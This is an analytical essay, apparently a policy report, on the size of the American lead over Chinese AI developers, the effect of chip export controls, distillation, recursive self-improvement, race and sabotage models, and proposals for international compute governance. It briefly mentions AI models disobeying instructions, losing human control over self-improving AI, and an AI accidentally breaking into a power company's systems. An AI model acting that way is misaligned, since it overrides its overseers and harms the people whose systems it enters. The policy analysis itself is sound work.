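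scaling01 draws a further distinction, between looking back and looking forward. Looking back, one asks how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. Looking forward, one asks how long Chinese developers will need to match the best American model of today. The forward gap is the lead time that matters for policy, but it is a forecast. On scaling01's trend lines, a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its launch, although Kimi K3 was only about five months behind looking back.

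No single company has held the American lead for long, and American companies overtake one another faster than Chinese companies catch up with them. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023, and the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

### Small score gaps and long time gaps

Other comparisons make the lead look negligible. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, based on ratings from a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. The top ratings are around 1,500, so the gap is about 40 points, and the American model would win about 56 votes in 100 against the Chinese one. The percentage means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent, but the American model's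 expected share of the votes would stay the same.

Percentages on an ordinary test have a different problem, which CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show well.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| University mathematics competition for schools (PUMaC) | 96% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
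| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Translating programs into other languages (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |

An easy test can't separate two models that both get nearly everything right. CAISI therefore estimates a difficulty for each task and an ability for each model, so that the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. On its scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 12.5. If DeepSeek's model solves a kind of task 97 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.8 per cent of the time, and the gap looks trivial. For tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should manage 93 per cent, and for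 those it solves one time in ten, 58 per cent.

The estimated lead depends as much on the choice of tests as on the arithmetic. DeepSeek's model looked comparable to American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek reported, and to models eight months old on CAISI's tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, and points out that the Artificial Analysis index, a private ranking, showed a steady gap where CAISI showed a widening one. CAISI did commit to its tests before seeing the results, but it built one of them, PortBench, itself, and outsiders can't inspect it. However, the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which come from an independent foundation, show a gap about as large. The eight-month estimate therefore looks credible for demanding, unfamiliar tasks, but too long for mathematics competitions.

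Developers have good reason to improve their scores on public tests more than on private ones. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many laboratories buy training data aimed at the tests they are behind on. American laboratories do this too, so the practice does not automatically favour China, but a laboratory trying to look as capable as the leaders gains more from it.

Two reasonable measurements of the same model can differ widely, as Kimi K3 shows. Moonshot published 35 results, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, a seven-week-old model, on 30 of them. The list included no serious mathematics or hacking. scaling01 estimates K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, but prefers the ECI, which adjusts for the difficulty of each test and puts the lag at about five months. In early results from Epoch, K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on research-level mathematics.

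*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 per cent on a hacking test, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the month before. K3's higher score agrees with AISI's own analysis, reported by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, which found that the gap between open and closed models on hacking had shrunk during the year. K3's overall hacking score is quite uncertain because it comes from that test alone, and the assessment does not give a lag in months.

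By the autumn, press reports conflicted on the size of the American lead. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported on 5 October that it had fallen to a record low of 3 per cent, from 15 per cent early in the year. Bloomberg Intelligence based this figure on one test, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. Less than two months later, Tom's Hardware reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one 65.

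Anthropic had released a stronger model in the meantime, and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models, so the two reports don't show that China suddenly fell behind. Tom's Hardware also says the lag could grow to nine months, but this is a forecast of what tighter controls will do rather than a measured lag.

### Models the public cannot use

Nearly all these comparisons date a model from its public release. Anthropic's employees were using Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, but selected partners got it only in April, and the public got a related model in June. A comparison of public models in May would have missed the most capable American model.

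ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's seven because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are the writer's own judgement, and the true figure must vary from model to model. It probably grew in the summer of 2026. scaling01 suspects that K3 seemed to catch up partly because American laboratories were holding back stronger models while the law on releasing them was uncertain.

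Looking back, the lag is the time since American laboratories first had a model as good as K3. Adding the secret model Mythos to the comparison does not change this lag, because K3 was nowhere near Mythos. But if the laboratories typically hold each model for two months before releasing it, they had a model as good as K3 two months before they released one, and the lag is two months longer. The dates that would settle this are in the laboratories' internal records.

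### What a compute embargo can add

A simple formula shows how much lead one could expect from chips alone. Suppose the leader has *k* times as much compute as its rival. The rival's compute grows *g*-fold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute *e* times as useful a year. After *t* years the rival's compute is worth (*g* × *e*)^*t* ÷ *k* times what the leader has today. The rival matches today's leader when that equals one, which gives:

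*t* = ln *k* ÷ (ln *g* + ln *e*)

If the leader has ten times as much compute as its rival (*k* = 10), and *g* and *e* are both 3, then *t* = ln 10 ÷ ln 9, or about 1.05 years. Doubling *k* to 20 adds under four months. To get a three-year lead from compute alone, the leader would need 729 times as much as its rival.

The leader keeps improving during that year. If its compute also triples annually, *k* stays at 10 and the lag stays at about a year. If the rival's compute only doubles each year while the leader's triples, the lag starts at 15 months and grows by almost three months a year. A ban on chipmaking equipment slows the growth of the rival's compute, as in the second case, so it may do little at first and still matter more in the end than a ban on the chips themselves.

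The formula makes three strong assumptions:

- The rival gets every improvement in algorithms as soon as the leader does.
- The rival does not copy the leader's models by distillation.
- Effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, determines how capable a model is.

The third is only roughly true. In July 2025 Grok 4, from the American company xAI, scored 147 on Epoch's index and a Qwen model from Alibaba scored 145, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much training compute as the Qwen model, though it calls its Grok 4 figure speculative. Under the formula, a rival with a hundredth of the compute would be about two years behind.

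Chinese laboratories might also make up for scarce chips by inventing better algorithms. Epoch AI doubts it, because laboratories with the most compute can run the most experiments, and companies such as OpenAI and Google made most of the big advances, including the basic design of today's language models. A laboratory with little compute can more easily replicate others' advances than make its own.

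If the rival learns of each algorithm *d* years late, its lag becomes:

*t* = (ln *k* + *d* × ln *e*) ÷ (ln *g* + ln *e*)

If *g* and *e* are both 3, six months of secrecy add three months to the lead, nearly as much as halving the rival's compute. Secrecy would be hard to maintain for that long, since DeepSeek took only four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model.

### Faster algorithms

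Nobody knows *e* precisely. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes *e* about 3. Other published estimates go as high as 60. The highest estimates compare the compute that first produced a capability with the least compute later needed to match it. The table keeps *g* at 3 and gives lags in months.

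| *e* | Lag if *k* = 10 | Lag if *k* = 16 | Added by halving the rival's compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 12.6 | 15.1 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

The faster algorithms improve, the less a compute embargo delays a rival who can use the same algorithms, and the more secrecy about algorithms extends the lead. When *e* is 60, six months of secrecy add almost five months to the lead, three times what halving the rival's compute adds.

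Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that fast progress in algorithms does not make the leader's chips pointless, because better efficiency has two effects. The access effect lets more people reach a given capability, while the performance effect lets everyone get more out of the compute they already have.

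Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and *e* is 3. A company that has enough compute for only 10²⁵ will be able to train an equally good model in about two years without buying more chips. By then the original developer, also with its existing chips, can train a model that would take 10²⁷ operations today. The capability has spread, but the leader still has ten times as much effective compute. It therefore still tends to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

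The performance effect helps the leader only while additional effective compute still brings useful gains. Once a model can do a task almost perfectly, as with the mathematics competitions in CAISI's tests, the rival catches up on that task however far ahead the leader goes. An embargo on compute can therefore preserve a lead at the frontier, but it can only delay the rival in reaching any fixed capability.

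### How much of the lag the controls explain

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, made the most direct attempt to explain the observed lag. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even including what the Chinese rent abroad. IFP calculates from the historical relationship between compute and capability that this should put China about 13 months behind, close to the 15 months the formula gives when *g* and *e* are 3. China is actually about six and a half months behind, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation.

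80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Under the formula, that would halve their lag, because they would trail by a factor of 4 instead of 16, and ln 4 is half of ln 16.

IFP had little evidence on distillation, mainly DeepSeek's published experiment with its R1 model. ChinaTalk's writer thinks the true benefit of following is larger, because Chinese laboratories can also wait a few months and buy the same training materials cheaply. But a lag of six or seven months does not itself show that distillation is responsible, since a 16-fold disadvantage with *e* at 60 also gives 6.4 months in the table above. The highest estimates of *e* come from models that matched earlier ones and may have learned from them, so adding distillation to those estimates could count it twice.

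These figures don't show how much the controls contributed, because without them American companies would still have a compute advantage, *k*₀, even if they sold China every chip it wanted. If a 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds about three and a quarter months, and the controls add that much delay for each doubling between *k*₀ and 16.

| American advantage without controls (*k*₀) | Added delay, ignoring distillation | Added delay if distillation recovers half |
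| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 2 times | 10 months | 5 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3 months |
| 8 times | 3 months | 1.5 months |

The controls account for the whole lag only if China would otherwise have as much compute as the United States, which is very unlikely. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together have about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If compute followed revenue, *k*₀ would be about 10 and the controls would account for roughly one month of the lag.

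Chinese laboratories' AI revenue probably understates how many chips China would buy. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for chips out of their other businesses, and a shortage of chips holds down revenue by limiting how many customers a laboratory can serve. Companies applied to sell China more than three million chips in six months.

The lead also depends on chip supply. Nvidia can sell every advanced chip it gets, so each one that goes to China is probably one that an American company can't have. If the United States has 16 units of compute to China's one, moving two units to China cuts the ratio to 14 to 3, or less than five to one.

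A *k*₀ of around 4 therefore seems a reasonable guess. If it is right, the controls account for about three months of the six- or seven-month lag, and the rest would exist without them. The evidence is consistent with the controls adding anything from one to five months.

The history of the gap suggests that the controls explain only part of the American lead. Chinese models were 14 months behind in May 2024, the longest lag that Epoch has recorded. Chinese companies had been able to buy the H800 legally until the previous autumn, so a shortage of chips can't have been the main reason for that lag. Over the next two years the United States tightened the controls and the lag roughly halved. This suggests that learning how to build large models, partly from American ones, changed the gap more than the controls did, although the lag might have fallen further without them.

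Other shortages would also remain if the chip controls ended. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, and that pay at Chinese laboratories was around an eighth of the American level. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. The chip controls indirectly cause some of this trouble with recruiting, because researchers want to work where they can run large experiments. China has more electricity than the United States, but Qian argues that this can't make up for a shortage of chips and memory.

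Anthropic goes further and claims that Chinese laboratories already have world-class talent and lag because they lack compute. It competes with those laboratories and benefits from controls on them, so its claim needs independent support. Qian provides some by agreeing that chips are the tightest constraint, but they could be the tightest constraint without accounting for most of the lag.

An embargo without leaks would add more to the lead. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, 80,000 Hours reports, and American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's computing power by the end of 2027. If China had only its own chips, the 50-fold disadvantage would put it about 18 months behind by IFP's reckoning, or nine months if distillation still recovered half of the gap. Nine months is nearly three months more than the present lag. The lag would grow slowly,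 since the chips China already has will work for years.

Researchers could narrow these estimates with better data, especially on how much compute went into each Chinese model and how much of that compute came from smuggled or rented American chips. They would also need the dates when American laboratories first had each model internally, and scores on tests that neither side had seen. Chinese companies' own records of postponed or scaled-down training runs would be even more useful, much as Western governments learned more about Soviet needs from the Farewell documents than from any trade statistics.

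Events at the end of 2026 partly test how much losing access to chips delays Chinese AI companies. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, reportedly postponed releases because it had lost access to rented chips. If true, this is direct evidence of added delay, although a company with a late product may have a motive to blame the American government. The effect is hard to isolate because American laboratories tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. ChinaTalk relays Anthropic's claim that its measures cut the data that distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is struggling with the change.

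Comparing companies and types of task could help to separate the two causes. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, so losing rented American ones should hurt it less than Zhipu, while both face the same defences against distillation. Hiding a model's reasoning makes its mathematical ability much harder to copy, but a customer who uses an American model for programming can still see the code it writes and the steps it takes. If Chinese models fall behind in mathematics but keep pace in programming, the new defences are probably responsible. If they fall behind about equally in both, the missing chips are the more likely cause.

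## What a lead of months can be used for

A lead of six or seven months is worth keeping only if the country that has it can do something with the time. The argument for preserving the American lead in AI therefore needs four premises:

1. Being first gives a country an advantage it can use.
2. Withholding chips and models lengthens the lead at an acceptable cost.
3. The leader uses the extra time before it runs out.
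4. The rival's response does not cancel the gain.

All four conditions have to hold. The United States had an atomic monopoly for four years, far longer than any lead in AI, but gained little from it, partly because it built so few bombs in that time.

A country with a lead in AI could break into computers, or protect them, in ways its rivals could not yet match, because the best closed models are much better at hacking than any open-weight one. That advantage disappears once the rivals have an equally good model. To benefit for longer, the leader would have to use those few months to gain a lasting advantage, and the way usually suggested is to have AI do AI research.

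### AI that speeds up AI research

A better model may help its makers find better algorithms, which let them build an even better model sooner. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. If it is strong enough, the country that enters it first might pull so far ahead that even a short head start would be decisive.

Anthropic's figures suggest that the loop has begun. Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company previewed Claude Code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lines of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also cites self-reported productivity gains of about four times in the report Anthropic published with Mythos Preview, and of 1.4 to 2 times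 in a survey of technical workers by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

None of these figures measures discoveries. An engineer can add eight times as much code without learning anything new, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, so research has to become more productive to keep up its pace. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress without more researchers or chips. By their estimate, this requires each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. The gains that engineers have reported since coding agents appeared suggest about 9 per cent per point.

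Their figures imply that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If each point makes research 15 per cent more productive, the doubling makes research roughly twice as productive, just enough for the next doubling to take as long as the last. If each point adds only 9 per cent, research becomes about one and a half times as productive, and the next doubling takes about a third longer unless the laboratory adds people or chips.

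The estimate is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". But *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites several researchers who think AI agents have so far made only the easiest improvements. If they are right, part of the recent gain will not recur.

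Even a self-sustaining acceleration would not by itself lengthen the lead. If each side's research speed depends only on how good its own models are, the rival goes through the same acceleration six months after the leader. In the example below, the leader's research runs at ten times its old speed for a year and then drops back. The table shows progress in months of research at the old speed.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
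| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 12 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 18 | 126 | 120 | 6 |

The rival is always six months behind, but for half a year that lag amounts to five years of progress at the old pace. Once both sides have finished accelerating, the gap returns to its original size. The leader therefore has a short period of great superiority. It can extend that period only by using it to stop the rival from following, for example by disabling the rival's data centers.

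The lead would lengthen if the rival could not accelerate as much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If automated researchers need experiments as much as human ones do, a country short of chips would gain less from automating research. This is probably the best reason to keep an advantage in compute now, although a shortage of chips could also stop the leader from accelerating.

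The effect of secrecy is less certain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements shared between organisations can make the whole field accelerate by itself, even when no single organisation could. In that situation, a leader that kept all its discoveries secret would protect its lead but might miss the acceleration, while sharing them would accelerate its rivals too.

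### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters as much as people in this debate assume. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country gains power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, by spreading it through the whole economy, which usually takes decades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and Britain had excellent scientists, but the United States overtook Britain because its many ordinary mechanical engineers spread machine tools through one industry after another. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States stayed ahead because it spread computers more widely.

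Weak absorption of technology held back Soviet industry, and in Ding's theory absorption matters for leaders as well as followers. If he is right, a Chinese factory that makes good use of a seven-month-old model will do better than an American one that has not worked out how to use the latest. Most firms seem to be at an early stage of absorbing AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

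China also has an advantage in spreading its models abroad because most of its best ones are free to download. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

The best reply to Ding is that AI may spread faster than electricity did. Electricity took decades partly because people had to redesign factories and learn new trades, and an AI system that can do the work itself might remove some of that delay. Some uses also need no diffusion. An intelligence agency with one very good hacking model can use it at once, even if the rest of the country has not adopted AI. Ding's argument is therefore stronger for economic power than for espionage or the research loop.

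His theory also gives chip controls a different purpose. Companies need chips both to train models and to run them for customers. A shortage might limit how many Chinese firms can afford to use the best Chinese model more than it delays that model, and a lag measured from test scores would not show this effect.

### The price of denial

The American controls probably add one to five months to the lead. Their most immediate drawback is the risk of retaliation. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the United States restricted rented computing in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* points out that China had only suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that the suspension was due to expire later that month. American firms need these minerals for products such as radar,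 infrared lenses and ammunition. China could also bring back its controls on rare earths, which are used in electric motor magnets.

The Soviet Union had no comparable leverage over American industry. China also has a reason to hold back, because new controls on rare earths would wreck a trade truce it wants to keep. So far it has mostly just threatened to retaliate, but American officials must consider that threat each time they tighten the rules.

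Denial also encourages China to replace what it cannot buy. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he could accept selling China no chips at all, but that China would then make them itself, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was less worried. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview that day in which he said China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chip industry, and that it was "probably many years behind". If he is right, China is accepting slower AI development now in return for independence later, and the United States will not feel the full harm for years.

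Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. Such a ban would keep the chips where officials could watch them, but it would also give friendly countries, some of which had lost access to Anthropic's models in June, another reason to look for a different supplier.

Whether one to five months is worth this price depends on what the United States does with them.

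### Spending the lead on safety and defence

A leader can use the time to make its own systems safer. It can test a model for longer before releasing it, or stop training while researchers work out why the last model disobeyed instructions. The main reason to do so, given in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, is that if AI systems come to build their own successors, people may lose control of them, and securing the systems, monitoring them and shaping how they behave all become much more important.

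Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wanted laboratories to let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry to coordinate how fast it advanced, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

If every American laboratory stopped for three months while Chinese ones carried on, a seven-month lead would shrink to roughly four. Working at half speed for six months would have the same effect. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese laboratories learn a good deal from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from.

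A single company's lead is much shorter than the country's, because its American competitors are close behind. If the company paused for three months, one of them would probably overtake it, while the national lead would hardly change. Its managers would bear the loss, and the public would be little safer. Industry-wide coordination would solve this problem, but competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's approval.

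The US government has been reluctant to give up any of its lead. After his September meeting with Xi Jinping, Trump said he did not want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using. This supports the standard objection to giving up part of a lead, that a leader facing competition always finds a reason to keep it. Officials who think the lead itself provides safety will not give up three months of it for testing.

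Companies have accepted checks that take them little time. On 3 December Trump's AI task force met six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI safety, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor might find a reason to delay a model, but none of the agreed milestones limits how fast a company may develop one.

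Some researchers think it would be a mistake to rely on a pause just before the critical moment. In a 2022 study of the Manhattan Project, which Hatz reviews, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that the main ideas got out of Los Alamos despite wartime security. A laboratory that put off its safety work until it was close to a very powerful system would therefore have rivals just behind it and hardly any time left. Ord's argument favours doing the work early, which does not require a lead.

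Giving a new model to defenders first is easier for a company under competition, because it can keep developing the next one. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April. The defenders' head start lasts until an equally capable model is available to everyone, which may take four to eleven months, judging by estimates of the American lead.

A good model can find software flaws in days, but repairing them takes longer. Each fix has to be written, tested and installed, and hospitals and factories often run old machines that are hard to update. Each fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so owners who are slow to install it may be in more danger than before. The months therefore help large technology companies most and small hospitals much less. Even so, finding flaws early so that they can be repaired is the clearest example of a laboratory using its lead for something other than extending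 it.

### Races, sabotage and trust

A rival can respond to a lead by taking more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this response. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1, and care slows it down. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team hates to lose.

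Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2, a fifth of the capability it would give up by being fully careful. Enmity is 0.5, so each team values a safe victory by its rival half as much as its own. If the leader is fully careful, the follower can win with a care level just under 0.8. That is worth nearly 0.8 to the follower, whereas a safe victory for the leader is worth only 0.5, so the follower races. The leader has to reduce its own care until the follower gains nothing by racing. This happens at 0.4, where the follower could win only with a care level below 0.2. Winning that way would be worth less than 0.2 to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5). The leader then wins, but with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

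In general, the leader's level of care is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the chance of disaster.

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

A longer lead reduces the danger in this model, which is a good argument for export controls. But halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead, and controls that double both the lead and the enmity leave the danger unchanged. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's progress, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks.

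The model's least realistic assumption is that all safety work is lost time. A company can't sell an AI system that ignores its customers' instructions, so some safety work pays for itself. The model also assumes a single finishing line, whereas American and Chinese laboratories have overtaken their own earlier systems many times without a decisive victory. In another model that Hatz reviews, by Stafford and colleagues (2022), safety work can increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. In both models, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous.

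American controls have not obviously made hostility between the United States and China much worse, though nobody can measure it. Xi greeted Trump with a hug at Shenzhen airport two days after the United States filed its rule on rented computing. The hug may only show that Beijing saw Trump as the official least likely to impose further controls.

A rival could also attack the leader. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any country making a bid for dominance through AI should expect sabotage. Its rivals would fear domination if the bid succeeded and catastrophe if the leader lost control of its system. They could begin by spying, then secretly interfere with training runs, then launch cyberattacks on data centers or power stations, and finally use missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after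 the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope that the prospect of sabotage will deter everyone from making such a bid.

Sabotage and air strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme by only months at a time, but a six-month delay would be enough to cancel a six-month lead in AI. For an American government counting on such a lead, similar attacks are therefore a more serious threat than they first appear.

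The strongest reply to Hendrycks and his co-authors is that the attacker has to act in time. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, but a country that wanted to sabotage a bid for dominance would have to detect it while it was under way. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* suggests that a system can begin to accelerate by itself before the results show it. The leader can also make sabotage harder by spreading its work over many data centers and keeping copies of its weights. The attacker may therefore have to choose between waiting for certainty until it is too late and risking a war over an ordinary training run.

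The leader might also deter the sabotage. Hatz describes a suggestion by Baum and colleagues (2022) that countries threaten to retaliate for attacks on important AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist. If that threat worked, it would remove much of the deterrent that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so each would have to take the other's threat seriously.

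Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arguing that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose because it becomes more dangerous as the power at stake grows. A government would join the race only if it thought superintelligence would give the winner decisive military power, but such power would also give rivals every reason to go to war rather than lose. The same power would be disastrous if the winner could not control its AI, and would threaten democracy if a few people in the winning country controlled it.

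They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, which is easier to escape than the better-known prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would prefer that nobody raced, and races only because it expects the other to. Reliable inspection could therefore be enough to stop the race.

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on both governments believing in the danger. An official who thinks his own country can control its AI, and that victory would be permanent, is still in a prisoner's dilemma and will race. Their argument applies most directly to people who want to keep the lead because they expect AI to decide who rules the world. It applies less to people with a smaller ambition, such as staying six months ahead to protect power stations from hackers.

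Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, seems to have grown more worried about control. In an essay on 22 November 2026, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

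### Proposals to share control

If both sides would rather not race, the leader may do best to trade its lead for an agreement before it loses that lead. Stimson argued for something similar in 1945. Nuclear precedents shape most of the detailed proposals for AI, in which chips take the place of uranium.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency to check how countries regulate their most advanced AI. Only countries that passed its inspections could import the best chips. A joint project of the United States and its allies would train the largest models, and might later make agreements with rivals. Belfield thinks chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear equipment, because many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three manufacturers, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's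 list has 6 to 59.

Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing without seeing companies' secrets. In one method Belfield describes, they send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspectors learn only whether the chip was in use.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to stop large training runs. Limits built into the chips might prevent them from exceeding a set number of operations, running without a current licence or connecting to chips outside a fixed group. A global register would track every chip from the factory onwards. The paper acknowledges that much of this hardware is not ready.

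Any fixed limit on compute would also go out of date as algorithms improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore let regulators lower the limit as models needed less compute to reach a given level of performance.

China would have to believe that it would gain from such an agreement. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, warn that a rival will not see a plan as fair if it makes one country's advantage permanent, as the Soviet Union thought the Baruch Plan would. The main inducement Belfield proposes is access to American chips, which loses value as China learns to do without them. The low Chinese orders for H200s that Bessent mentioned are therefore also a sign that the American bargaining position is weaker.

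### The talks between the United States and China

According to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. Officials met again in September. Roytburg calls this the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but Biden's officials held one with China in Geneva in 2024.

At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the American name for the dialogue, while the Chinese government called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which otherwise make the same modest promise to "exchange views on risks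 and benefits".

The incident channel could be useful even if the two sides distrust each other. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese power company by accident, both governments would want Beijing to know quickly that nobody had ordered the break-in.

Bessent had larger hopes for the dialogue, and said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models before release. A separate study by Ding, which Hatz summarises, suggests this may be difficult. It examined American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple techniques were easier to share, while complex ones required close cooperation and a great deal of trust because each side risked exposing its secrets. Similarly, a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid would reveal a lot about how the test's designers think such an attack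 should be carried out.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. This would be a much broader commitment than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the new commitment. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check it. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI should always remain under human control.

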